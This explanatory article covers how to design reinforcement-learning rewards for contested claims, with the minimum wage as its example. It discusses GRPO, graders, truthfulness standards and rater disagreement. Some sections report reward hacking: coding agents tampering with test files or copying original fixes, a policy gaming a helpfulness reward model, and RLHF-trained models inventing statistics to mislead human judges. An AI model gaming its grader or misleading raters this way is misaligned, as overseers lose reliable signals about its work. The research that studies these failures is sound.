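# Specifying a reward for statements whose truth is contested

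## What a reward signal is and why contested statements lack one

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving each of its attempts at a task a numerical score, called the reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Its developers then use reinforcement learning to push it towards the answers they want, such as correct solutions, working code and helpful replies. At this stage, they have to express whatever they want from the model through the reward.

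A numerical reward is easy to specify for an answer to an arithmetic problem. It is much harder to specify for a contested statement, meaning one that informed people disagree on and no accepted check can settle, such as "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment." A developer can still assign a number to an answer about the minimum wage and train a model on it, but it is hard to know what the model has learned as a result.

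### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, the text a user types in, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The grader, which can be a program, another model or a group of people, turns each answer into a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training the policy on these rewards.

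One round of GRPO goes as follows. The policy answers the same prompt several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. The grader scores each answer. The procedure then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

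Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers. Finally, the procedure adjusts the model to make the words of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. To prevent abrupt changes, it caps how much any one update can gain by shifting an answer's probability and penalizes KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself.

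If four answers score 1, 0, 0, 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. If they score 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so the answer that scored 1 gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four scores are identical, every advantage is zero (implementations avoid the division by zero) and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026) estimated in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that 44% of groups have identical scores when the policy gives eight answers per problem, based on the measured difficulty of 215,608 mathematics problems.

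The formula has no term for whether a score is right. If the two answers scoring 1 in the first example are false and the two scoring 0 are true, the advantages are still +1, −1, −1, +1, and the policy drifts towards the false answers. As Bay and Yearick put it, GRPO "does not decide truth by itself"; it takes a list of rewards from outside. *DeepSeekMath* used scores from a learned model of answer quality, and a year later *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the same Chinese company, used scores from fixed rules with the same expression for the advantage. The loop therefore amplifies whatever the grader accepts, and it can amplify a rare mistake quite strongly. If a grader rejects fifteen answers out of sixteen and wrongly accepts the last, that answer gets an advantage of about 3.9.

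### Where the score comes from

Developers mostly use three kinds of grader. The oldest in chatbot training is a reward model based on human opinion. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer trains the reward model to predict their choices. The model then grades the many answers that no person will read. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

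*What Broke & Why* (2026) defines a verifiable reward as one that a program can check, rather than a learned model's approximation of a judgment. In the *DeepSeek-R1* work, the policy had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a script could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, the grader ran the code against test cases.

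The third option is a model judge, a language model that scores the answer, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI, describe unit tests and rubric-reading models as the typical graders now. These options can also be combined, as when DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers in which another language model, rather than people, had picked the better answer.

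*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) compares tests, model judges and expert reviewers as sources of reward for programming work. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Model judges are also easy to run at scale and get closer to the user's intent, but a policy that keeps improving learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers are hard to fool and good at judging whether work meets the user's intent, but they can't read enough of it.

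The same score can also be used without training the model. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N answers, the grader scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The result depends on the grader as completely as it does in training, and a larger N gives more chances for a bad answer to receive a high score.

### Proxy and intended reward

The intended reward is the quantity the designer wants to raise. For factual answers, that is presumably truth, which people often can't observe directly. The proxy reward is the score the grader gives. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the intended reward stays the same or falls.

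*DeepSeek-R1* gives an example. When its developers trained against the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. They therefore limited their use of this proxy, adding the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

Mechanical checks are also proxies, though closer ones. The Qwen Team's coding agents learned to pass tests by looking up the original fix or tampering with the test files. These shortcuts accounted for 28.57% of resolved tasks on three versions of a standard benchmark. The team reduced that share to 0.56% by filtering out badly specified tasks and monitoring the agents' behaviour.

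Both discoveries depended on a second source of information. DeepSeek had the Codeforces results, and the Qwen Team had the record of what its agents did to pass. Answers about the minimum wage have no such independent check, so a rising reward looks the same whether the answers are becoming truer or only more agreeable to the grader.

### From approval to checking

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, laid out much of this problem in a 2023 talk on why language models hallucinate, or fluently state falsehoods, which The Decoder reported. Part of his explanation concerned the training that comes before any reward. If developers train a model to give the correct title of the Han Solo spin-off film, but the model didn't pick up that title in earlier training, it learns to answer without knowing. Schulman thought reinforcement learning could help by teaching a model when to admit uncertainty,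 but he saw a problem with the reward. A reward model trained on rankings predicts which of two answers is better and gives no useful signal of how much better. Raters also often lack the information to verify a claim, so they reward "what's convincing, what sounds right". He worried about predictions and new ideas, which can be correct and still sound unconvincing at first, and this concern applies directly to contested statements.

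In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI veteran, made the complaint more bluntly. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2024), he called a reward model "just a vibe check", a proxy for what looks good to people that a model soon learns to game. He contrasted this with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players after playing against itself and training on wins. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* relays his thought experiment about training AlphaGo with RLHF instead. People would have compared pairs of board positions and said which they preferred, and perhaps 100,000 of these comparisons would have been used to train a reward model. AlphaGo would then have learned to reach positions that looked good to people, whether or not they led to a win.

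The rules of Go determine the winner, so two players who disagree about a position can play it out and count. Economists who disagree about the effects of a minimum wage increase have no such procedure. They may share the same employment figures and still differ over which places make a fair comparison, how long to wait for an effect, and what would have happened without the increase. Whoever trains a model on the question must base the reward on something other than a final result, and most of the candidates are somebody's judgment.

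Karpathy also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. The great success that followed was in closed domains. *DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025, reported that training on rule-checked answers alone had raised a model's score on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its developers refused to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because, they said, policies hack them in long training runs. They also reported that they could not build a dependable reward for tasks such as writing, so they relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

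By December 2025, Karpathy was calling training on verifiable rewards the major new stage in building language models (quoted in Willison, 2025). Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, noted that developers still applied it mainly to mathematics and code. They have since been extending it to other areas. Barber and Denain found strong growth in office work such as filing reports and building spreadsheets, where a grader can compare the result with a reference, and their interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the quality they cared about most. Scale AI's 2026 talk *New Frontier of AI* contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited gains in research planning and strategic decisions, where verification is weak or comes late.

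In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner asked where else a machine can grade answers to hard problems, and how far improvement in the graded areas spills over into the rest. Spillover could help with contested statements, because a model that learned careful reasoning from mathematics might apply it to economics without anyone grading its economics answers. There is little evidence on this. One founder of a company that builds training tasks told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks do not transfer to other abilities especially well.

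### Is "hard to verify" a fixed property?

Some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions for verifiability: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed. Some tasks, though, take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

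On Wei's account, people can make a task easier to verify by preparing a better way to check it. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases does the same for code.

A rival argument is that some tasks may have looked uncheckable only because early models did them so badly that a grader couldn't tell better attempts from worse ones. In one test of this idea, twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, were asked to write code reproducing a 2018 AI safety experiment, and three attempts from each were scored against a list of 14 requirements. Nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded as pass or fail, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023, the same list would have shown little difference between attempts.

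In GRPO, if every attempt at a task scores zero, every advantage is zero, and the task appears hopeless however good the check is. Several builders of training tasks who spoke to Barber and Denain therefore wanted a model to succeed at least 2 to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 tries, before they would use a task. One noted that tasks with no successes at first can become learnable later in the same run.

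The argument is persuasive for research engineering, and it is a good reason not to dismiss a task because last year's models did poorly at it. It is much weaker for contested statements. The 14 requirements existed because a published experiment had already established what a correct reproduction was, so Wei's first condition was met before any model made an attempt. The claim that raising the minimum wage reduces employment does not meet that condition, and better attempts would not change this, since a stronger model can presumably write a better case for either side. A longer list of requirements can still score the parts of an answer that have an agreed standard, such as whether a quoted figure appears in the cited study, but it cannot score the disputed conclusion.

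## Sorting statements by why their truth is disputed

Before choosing a grader, a designer has to decide what the reward should track. Whether it should track truth depends on why people dispute the statement, because the reason determines whether anyone could ever supply a correct score. Asking what would end the dispute helps identify that reason.

### Five statements about the minimum wage

A dispute over the statement "The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour" can be settled by looking up the rate, because the law sets it. The correct reward is 1 for an answer that gives the rate in force and 0 for any other answer. A script can compute this reward, as long as someone updates the answer key when Congress changes the rate.

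The statement "A moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces employment" is either true or false, at least once someone defines "moderate" and specifies whether "employment" means jobs or hours. Economists disagree about it because they read the evidence differently, and better evidence might settle it one day. The correct reward would go to the true answer, but nobody can compute that reward now. A grader can assess whether the cited studies found what the answer attributes to them, and whether the conclusion is stronger than they allow.

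The statement "US unemployment will average more than 5% next year" can be settled by waiting, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish the figure. The correct reward can't be determined until then, and it should depend on the probability the model gave. If the model put the chance at 30% and unemployment then averaged more than 5%, the model was not simply wrong, so a fair score needs many forecasts.

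Full-time work at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour pays $15,080 a year. Whether the statement "The minimum wage is a living wage" is true depends on whether "living wage" means enough for a single adult or for a family, and on where they live. Once the speaker has defined the term, checking the statement is mostly arithmetic on wages and prices. The reward should go to an answer that gives its definition and is true under it.

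Two people could agree on every effect of raising the minimum wage and still disagree about the statement "the minimum wage should rise", because they give different weight to higher pay for some workers and lost jobs for others. No evidence makes the statement true or false. A designer can reward accurate supporting facts, a fair account of each side's case, or a conclusion that some chosen group endorses, but has to choose among these on grounds other than truth.

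### Five things a reward could track

For the employment statement, a designer could aim at truth, justification by the evidence, agreement with experts, an accurate report of the disagreement, or acceptability to all sides. An invented case shows how far apart these are. Suppose that moderate rises do reduce employment, though nobody can establish it. The published evidence, carefully weighed, makes it about 55% likely. In a survey, 30% of economists agree with the statement, 45% disagree and 25% are unsure. The best-scoring answers would then be:

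- Truth: "Yes, it does," even if the model guessed.
- Justification by the evidence: "Slightly more likely than not, and the evidence is weak." This would score just as well if the truth were the other way round.
- Agreement with experts: "No, it doesn't," which is the most common view in the survey and is false.
- Accurate report of the disagreement: the survey figures and an explanation of what divides the economists, with no verdict.
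- Acceptability to all sides: "A rise means weighing higher pay against possible job losses." Few people would object to this, and few would learn much from it.

Truth is the intended reward, and the other four are proxies with different weaknesses. Justification depends on a grader that can weigh evidence well. Rewarding agreement with experts reproduces the field's errors and penalizes a model that identifies one. Reporting the disagreement is informative for the employment statement but would be misleading for the current wage rate, where there is no disagreement worth reporting. Rewarding acceptability gives every group consulted something like a veto over facts it dislikes, even if the designer defines neutrality more carefully as balanced approval from opposing groups. For the employment statement, the most defensible choice is probably to reward justification together with an accurate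 report of the disagreement, since a designer can assess both without knowing whether the statement is true.

### A minimum standard of truthfulness

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, looked for a standard that outsiders could check. They distinguish truthfulness from honesty. For every statement $S$ that a system makes:

$$\text{Truthful: } \mathrm{states}(S) \Rightarrow \mathrm{true}(S) \qquad \text{Honest: } \mathrm{states}(S) \Rightarrow \mathrm{believes}(S)$$

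They prefer to enforce truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because it is hard to establish what a model believes. Enforcing honesty also leaves a loophole, because a model rewarded for both honesty and a false statement can satisfy both by coming to believe the statement.

Because no one knows every truth, one working standard is to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as such. In one version, evaluators and a benchmark group of AI systems each score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and the statement fails only if both scores are below a threshold. The evaluators must understand the subject at least as well as the model does. In 2021, a group of human experts could still do so on almost any question.

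An ambiguous statement's score is the average accuracy of its possible meanings, weighted by how likely a listener is to have each one in mind. Suppose 70% of listeners take "living wage" in a claim to mean enough for a family, and the claim has an accuracy of 0.05 on that reading. The other 30% take it to mean enough for a single adult in a cheap town, and the claim has an accuracy of 0.6 on that reading. The statement scores 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.215. A model could avoid being marked down for the ambiguity by specifying the meaning in its output.

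For answers that contain several claims, Evans and colleagues suggest measuring how bad each falsehood is as $(1-\text{accuracy})^a$, where a larger $a$ gives more weight to severe falsehoods. With $a=1$, four half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 add up to 2, twice the score of one complete falsehood. With $a=3$, they add up to 0.5, half the score of one complete falsehood.

They use the minimum wage as an example of a question on which people can confidently contradict each other without either side making an obvious error. They would consider it negligent to say flatly that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but would accept the claim that it does not seem to reduce employment substantially in most places, if the speaker adds that many people read the evidence differently.

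As a reward, this sets only a minimum standard. A careful yes and a careful no both pass, so a GRPO group of careful answers gives the model no signal about which answer is better supported. If some of the answers are blunt, the model learns to add caveats. Evans and colleagues foresaw that caveats could pile up and expected irritated users to push developers to reduce them. Training doesn't apply that pressure unless the designer penalizes needless hedging. A system that makes no statements also passes, so the reward also has to favor informative answers.

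### What a rater's label means

Many of the available signals come from people, and the same label can mean different things depending on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence model, raters supply independent information about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the authority model, a representative group has some right to decide how the system should behave.

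The raters' role determines what a designer may do with their labels. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer an answer that supports raising the minimum wage. If the raters are extending the designers' views, the other 40 labels are noise, and the designers can overrule all 100. If the raters are evidence of public opinion, the 60% is the finding, and recording only that the answer won discards it. If the raters have authority, a majority vote is a reasonable default, but designers who dismiss the dissenters or overrule the result undermine the reason for asking.

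InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, mostly followed the extension model. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when hiring raters.

Coyne recommends the evidence model for facts that don't depend on what anyone believes. This covers the wage rate and, with labour economists as raters, the employment statement. Statements about what people mean by "living wage" need evidence of how people use the term. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, as with whether the minimum wage should rise, Coyne rules out the evidence model and leaves extension or authority.

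Instructions often don't specify the rater's role. A rater told only that answers should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may try to guess company policy, give a personal opinion or estimate what the public thinks. A reward model trained on the resulting mix of ratings predicts none of these well. Coyne proposes collecting separate labels for each quality, but the designer must then decide how much weight to give each one.

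### What developers and governments ask for

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Two of them apply directly to contested statements. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, which is close to justification by the evidence. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which favours explaining a disagreement over giving a verdict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have answers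 too obvious to give much guidance on hard cases.

Graders can also apply the same rule differently. In August 2025 OpenAI used a model judge to rank answers according to the Spec and compared its rankings with those of members of the public. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. But OpenAI acknowledged that people could interpret a line such as "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" in many ways, and so rank answers differently. The judge had also learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may not come from the Spec.

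Anthropic treats *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on the model's intended character and says it aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. For politics, the company's more specific aim is "political even-handedness", which Fortune (2025) described as treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) asks for "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses". Accuracy and balance can conflict, and graders can disagree about balance alone. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the company used GPT-5 to check its Claude graders on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request.

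A US executive order of July 2025 turned similar aims into a purchasing rule (Federal Register, 2025). Federal agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual prompts truthfully and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The uncertainty clause fits the employment statement well, and the neutrality principle bears on whether the wage should rise.

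A Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance mandatory and gives contracting staff template language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Vendors must supply documentation, and the Pentagon must obtain enough information to decide whether a model complies. Technology companies have been uneasy about such terms. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that objected to parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

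### Deciding what counts as contested

All these rules depend on someone deciding which statements are contested, and people contest that decision too. The executive order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an "ideological dogma", a label that defenders of DEI would reject. An interest group can make a statement look open by continuing to dispute it after the evidence has settled the matter, and a government or company can declare a question settled while it is still open.

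The amount of public argument is a poor guide to whether the evidence is ambiguous. Evans and colleagues point to evolution and intelligent design, where powerful interests are at work but the evidence is not ambiguous. On the minimum wage, powerful interests are at work and the evidence is ambiguous. They propose treating a question as settled when it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly. This is a better test than the amount of public argument, though people can still dispute who has investigated thoroughly.

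They would also make misclassification less harmful. Evaluators would publish their reasoning, treat many judgments as provisional, and allow any claim that comes with suitable caveats. Even a statement that the Earth seems flat to the model would pass if it included the caveat that almost every scientist disagrees. This protects unpopular views that may turn out to be right, but does less to protect readers from a skilled persuader who has learned to add the caveats.

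A designer could instead let a representative panel decide. Coyne recommends the authority model for deciding whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, while accepting that who won is an objective fact. A panel may have a good claim to decide whether the chatbot should answer, but its vote isn't evidence of who won. A designer who used the vote as a truth label would train the chatbot to repeat the majority's mistakes.

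The most practical approach is to classify individual claims instead of whole topics. An answer about whether the minimum wage should rise might give the current rate, describe two studies, estimate the job losses and end with a view about fairness. A designer can check the rate without deciding whether "the minimum wage" is a contested topic. Some claims will still be borderline, and for those the designer can score the same answers under two classifications and see whether the ranking changes.

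| Statement | What would end the dispute | What the reward should track | Methods that could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour | Looking it up | Truth | Checking against a source |
| A moderate rise reduces employment | Better evidence, perhaps | Justification by the evidence and an accurate report of the disagreement | Source checks on cited findings; rubrics and model judges; expert raters; agreement between independent answers; debate |
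| Unemployment will average more than 5% next year | Waiting | The outcome, through the probability stated | Scoring stated confidence once the figure is out |
| The minimum wage is a living wage | Fixing a definition | Truth under a stated definition | A rubric that requires a definition; source checks on wages and prices |
| The minimum wage should rise | No factual finding | Accuracy of the supporting facts; fairness to each side or endorsement by a chosen group | Source checks and rubrics for the facts and arguments; human raters; approval from opposing groups |

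## Rewarding what human raters approve

In RLHF, the reward comes from a model of raters' choices, so it measures approval. Approval of a contested statement can differ from its truth for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

### From votes to a score

Most developers fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 method for turning pairwise comparisons into ratings. As Elle (2025) sets it out in *Reward Model Perspectives*, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

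$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Fitting adjusts $r$ until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible. Only the gap between two rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing.

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about whether a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces employment. Answer A says it doesn't, answer B says it does, and 60 raters prefer A. The gap between the two rewards that best fits these votes is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If 99 had preferred A, it would be about 4.6. The reward model therefore reflects how divided the raters were, provided the developer gives it all 100 votes. If the developer records only that A won, this comparison sets no upper limit on the gap.

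Policy training can remove the remaining trace of the raters' disagreement. In a GRPO group with two A answers and two B answers, the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1 whether the reward gap is 0.41 or 4.6, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Other versions of RLHF maximize the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. If the gap is 0.41 and the original model was equally likely to give A or B, the best policy under that objective gives A with odds of $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1. That is 60% of the time with β = 1, the same as the raters, and 98% with β = 0.1. In best-of-N selection, the user sees A whenever at least one of the N answers is an A.

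The formula also has no term for why people voted as they did, so the gap is 0.41 whatever their reasons. The 100 raters might know nothing about labour economics and pick whichever answer sounds more confident. They might be economists who have seen only the studies that A cites. Or they might all know the research well and disagree about which kind of study deserves more weight.

### Raters who cannot tell

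Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same behaviour in two public datasets of human ratings. In the first, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the second, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. These cases are extreme, but individual raters' scores differed by at least 15 points on 20% of closely matched pairs in the first dataset and 36% in the second.

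Adding raters would fix this only if the errors were random, and in the harm dataset they were not. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better. Consistency is also a weak test of competence, since a rater who always prefers the answer with more numbers in it is perfectly consistent.

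### Raters who see only part of the evidence

A competent rater can be wrong about what they are looking at. In an early robotics experiment, people watched video of a simulated hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting such a rating to what the rater believed had happened. In simplified notation:

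$$\text{rating} = \sum_i b_i w_i \qquad \text{intended reward} = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the value the rater places on feature $i$, $b_i$ is how strongly the rater believes the feature is present, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is actually present.

Suppose a rater wants an answer about employment to be clear and to cite a real study. The rater gives a 5 to a clear answer that cites an invented study, believing the study is real, and a 3 to a muddled answer that cites a real one. The second rating shows that a real study is worth 3 to this rater, so clarity must be worth 2. After correction, the clear answer scores 2 and ranks below the muddled one, which still scores 3.

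The correction needs varied ratings. If the rater had seen only clear answers with citations they believed, every rating would be 5, and nobody could tell how much of the 5 came from each feature. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs about the examples span, in the linear-algebra sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

A larger obstacle for contested statements is that the method requires the designer to know which features are really present. In the example, someone had to know that the study was invented. The method might show that raters value truth, but not which answer about employment is true. The method also requires a model of what the rater believes. Lang and Forré concede that nobody can specify this model exactly and suggest approximating it with a large pretrained model, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the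 idea.

### The dispute over whether RLHF teaches models to mislead

The best-known experiment on raters with limited evidence is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024, published at ICLR 2025). They chose tasks with known answers so that they could compare approval with correctness. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it against two reward models in turn, one fitted to people's judgments of such arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. In the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people check code.

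The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The readers had the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but only three minutes per question. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the judgments considerably:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
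|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models trained on the reading task invented statistics, picked out misleading quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests that people wrote, even when failing many of the full tests. Wen and colleagues presented these changes as an unintended result of ordinary training.

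In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that the training was ordinary. When they tried to build on the original code, they found that it cut each story off so early that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story. Under these conditions, the policy can't learn to answer correctly and the reward model can't detect its errors, so training can improve little besides persuasiveness. The trained models in their rerun gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

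Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy argue before it answered. The result reversed. The reward still rose, but accuracy rose with it, from 49% to 72%. (Their appendix describes a training curve that starts at 36% and ends at 70%.)

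They also tried the newer setup without the text that had been missing originally. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full story contributed. But the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. This casts doubt on their statement that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking. The change of model or prompt must have mattered too, and they did not separate their effects.

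According to the reanalysis, the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, because human evaluators can't read everything. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions this limit. That is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the reward models' inputs and the passage is not among them, though a reader could easily miss this. The reanalysis did not repeat the human judgments, the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment, where the code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

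The study is weak evidence that competently run RLHF makes models misleading. It better supports the narrower claim that training against a grader that can't see the evidence makes hurried people accept more wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose and the false-positive rate increased much less, which also supports the narrower claim. A developer can give a reading-comprehension grader the missing story, but no document contains the answer for the employment statement, so its grader is always closer to the one without the story than to the one with it.

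Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. In a separate study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test set called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

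### Raters who disagree for good reasons

Better evidence and more time would not remove every disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to agree on the scales. Agreement on the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a measure where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most on answers about psychosis and suicide, and least on answers about attention deficit disorder.

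Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had coherent reasons for their ratings. They agreed least on whether an answer respected the limits of what a chatbot should do. One psychiatrist gave high marks only to answers that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and so rated 92% of the answers at 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2. Training a model on the average of 3 would reward it for meeting a standard that no one in the study held.

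Three raters are enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. The agreement measure also counts it as disagreement when one psychiatrist is consistently stricter than another. Asking each psychiatrist to compare two answers would remove the effect of strictness. They would still disagree about whether a reminder is necessary, so one would choose the answer that included it and another might not care.

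Pooling ratings can discard an acceptable answer even when the raters agree. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians accepted or rejected each of three answers to locally relevant questions, with three people judging each question. The paper's opening example is the year of independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 79% of 107 questions, at least two of the three people accepted more than one answer, so a method that keeps only one answer would have dropped another that most of them found acceptable.

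The figure is not very striking, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and accepting that share at random would have produced the same pattern for about 80% of questions. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some rejected runners-up reflected a coherent local or practical point of view. The employment statement could easily produce this pattern, with the same economist accepting careful answers on both sides.

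### Does rewarding truth favour one political side?

Training a reward model on settled facts instead of preferences may not avoid these problems. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models that is now old. They trained each size separately on four sets of true and false statements, such as science questions and everyday facts. The reward models scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the lean usually grew with the size of the model. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences also leaned left.

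The lean was strong on labour unions and reversed on taxes. The truth-trained models were almost neutral on the minimum wage. Their overall effect of −0.050 plus the topic adjustment of +0.036 gives −0.014, where a negative number favours the left-leaning statement. The same sum for the preference-trained models is about −0.60, though their rewards are on a different scale.

Biased training data is one possible cause. Fulay and colleagues found very little political material in their fact datasets and removed it, but the models had already been trained on a great deal of other text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones in the training data of several open models, including a Pythia model. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. The test may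 also be skewed, since GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements.

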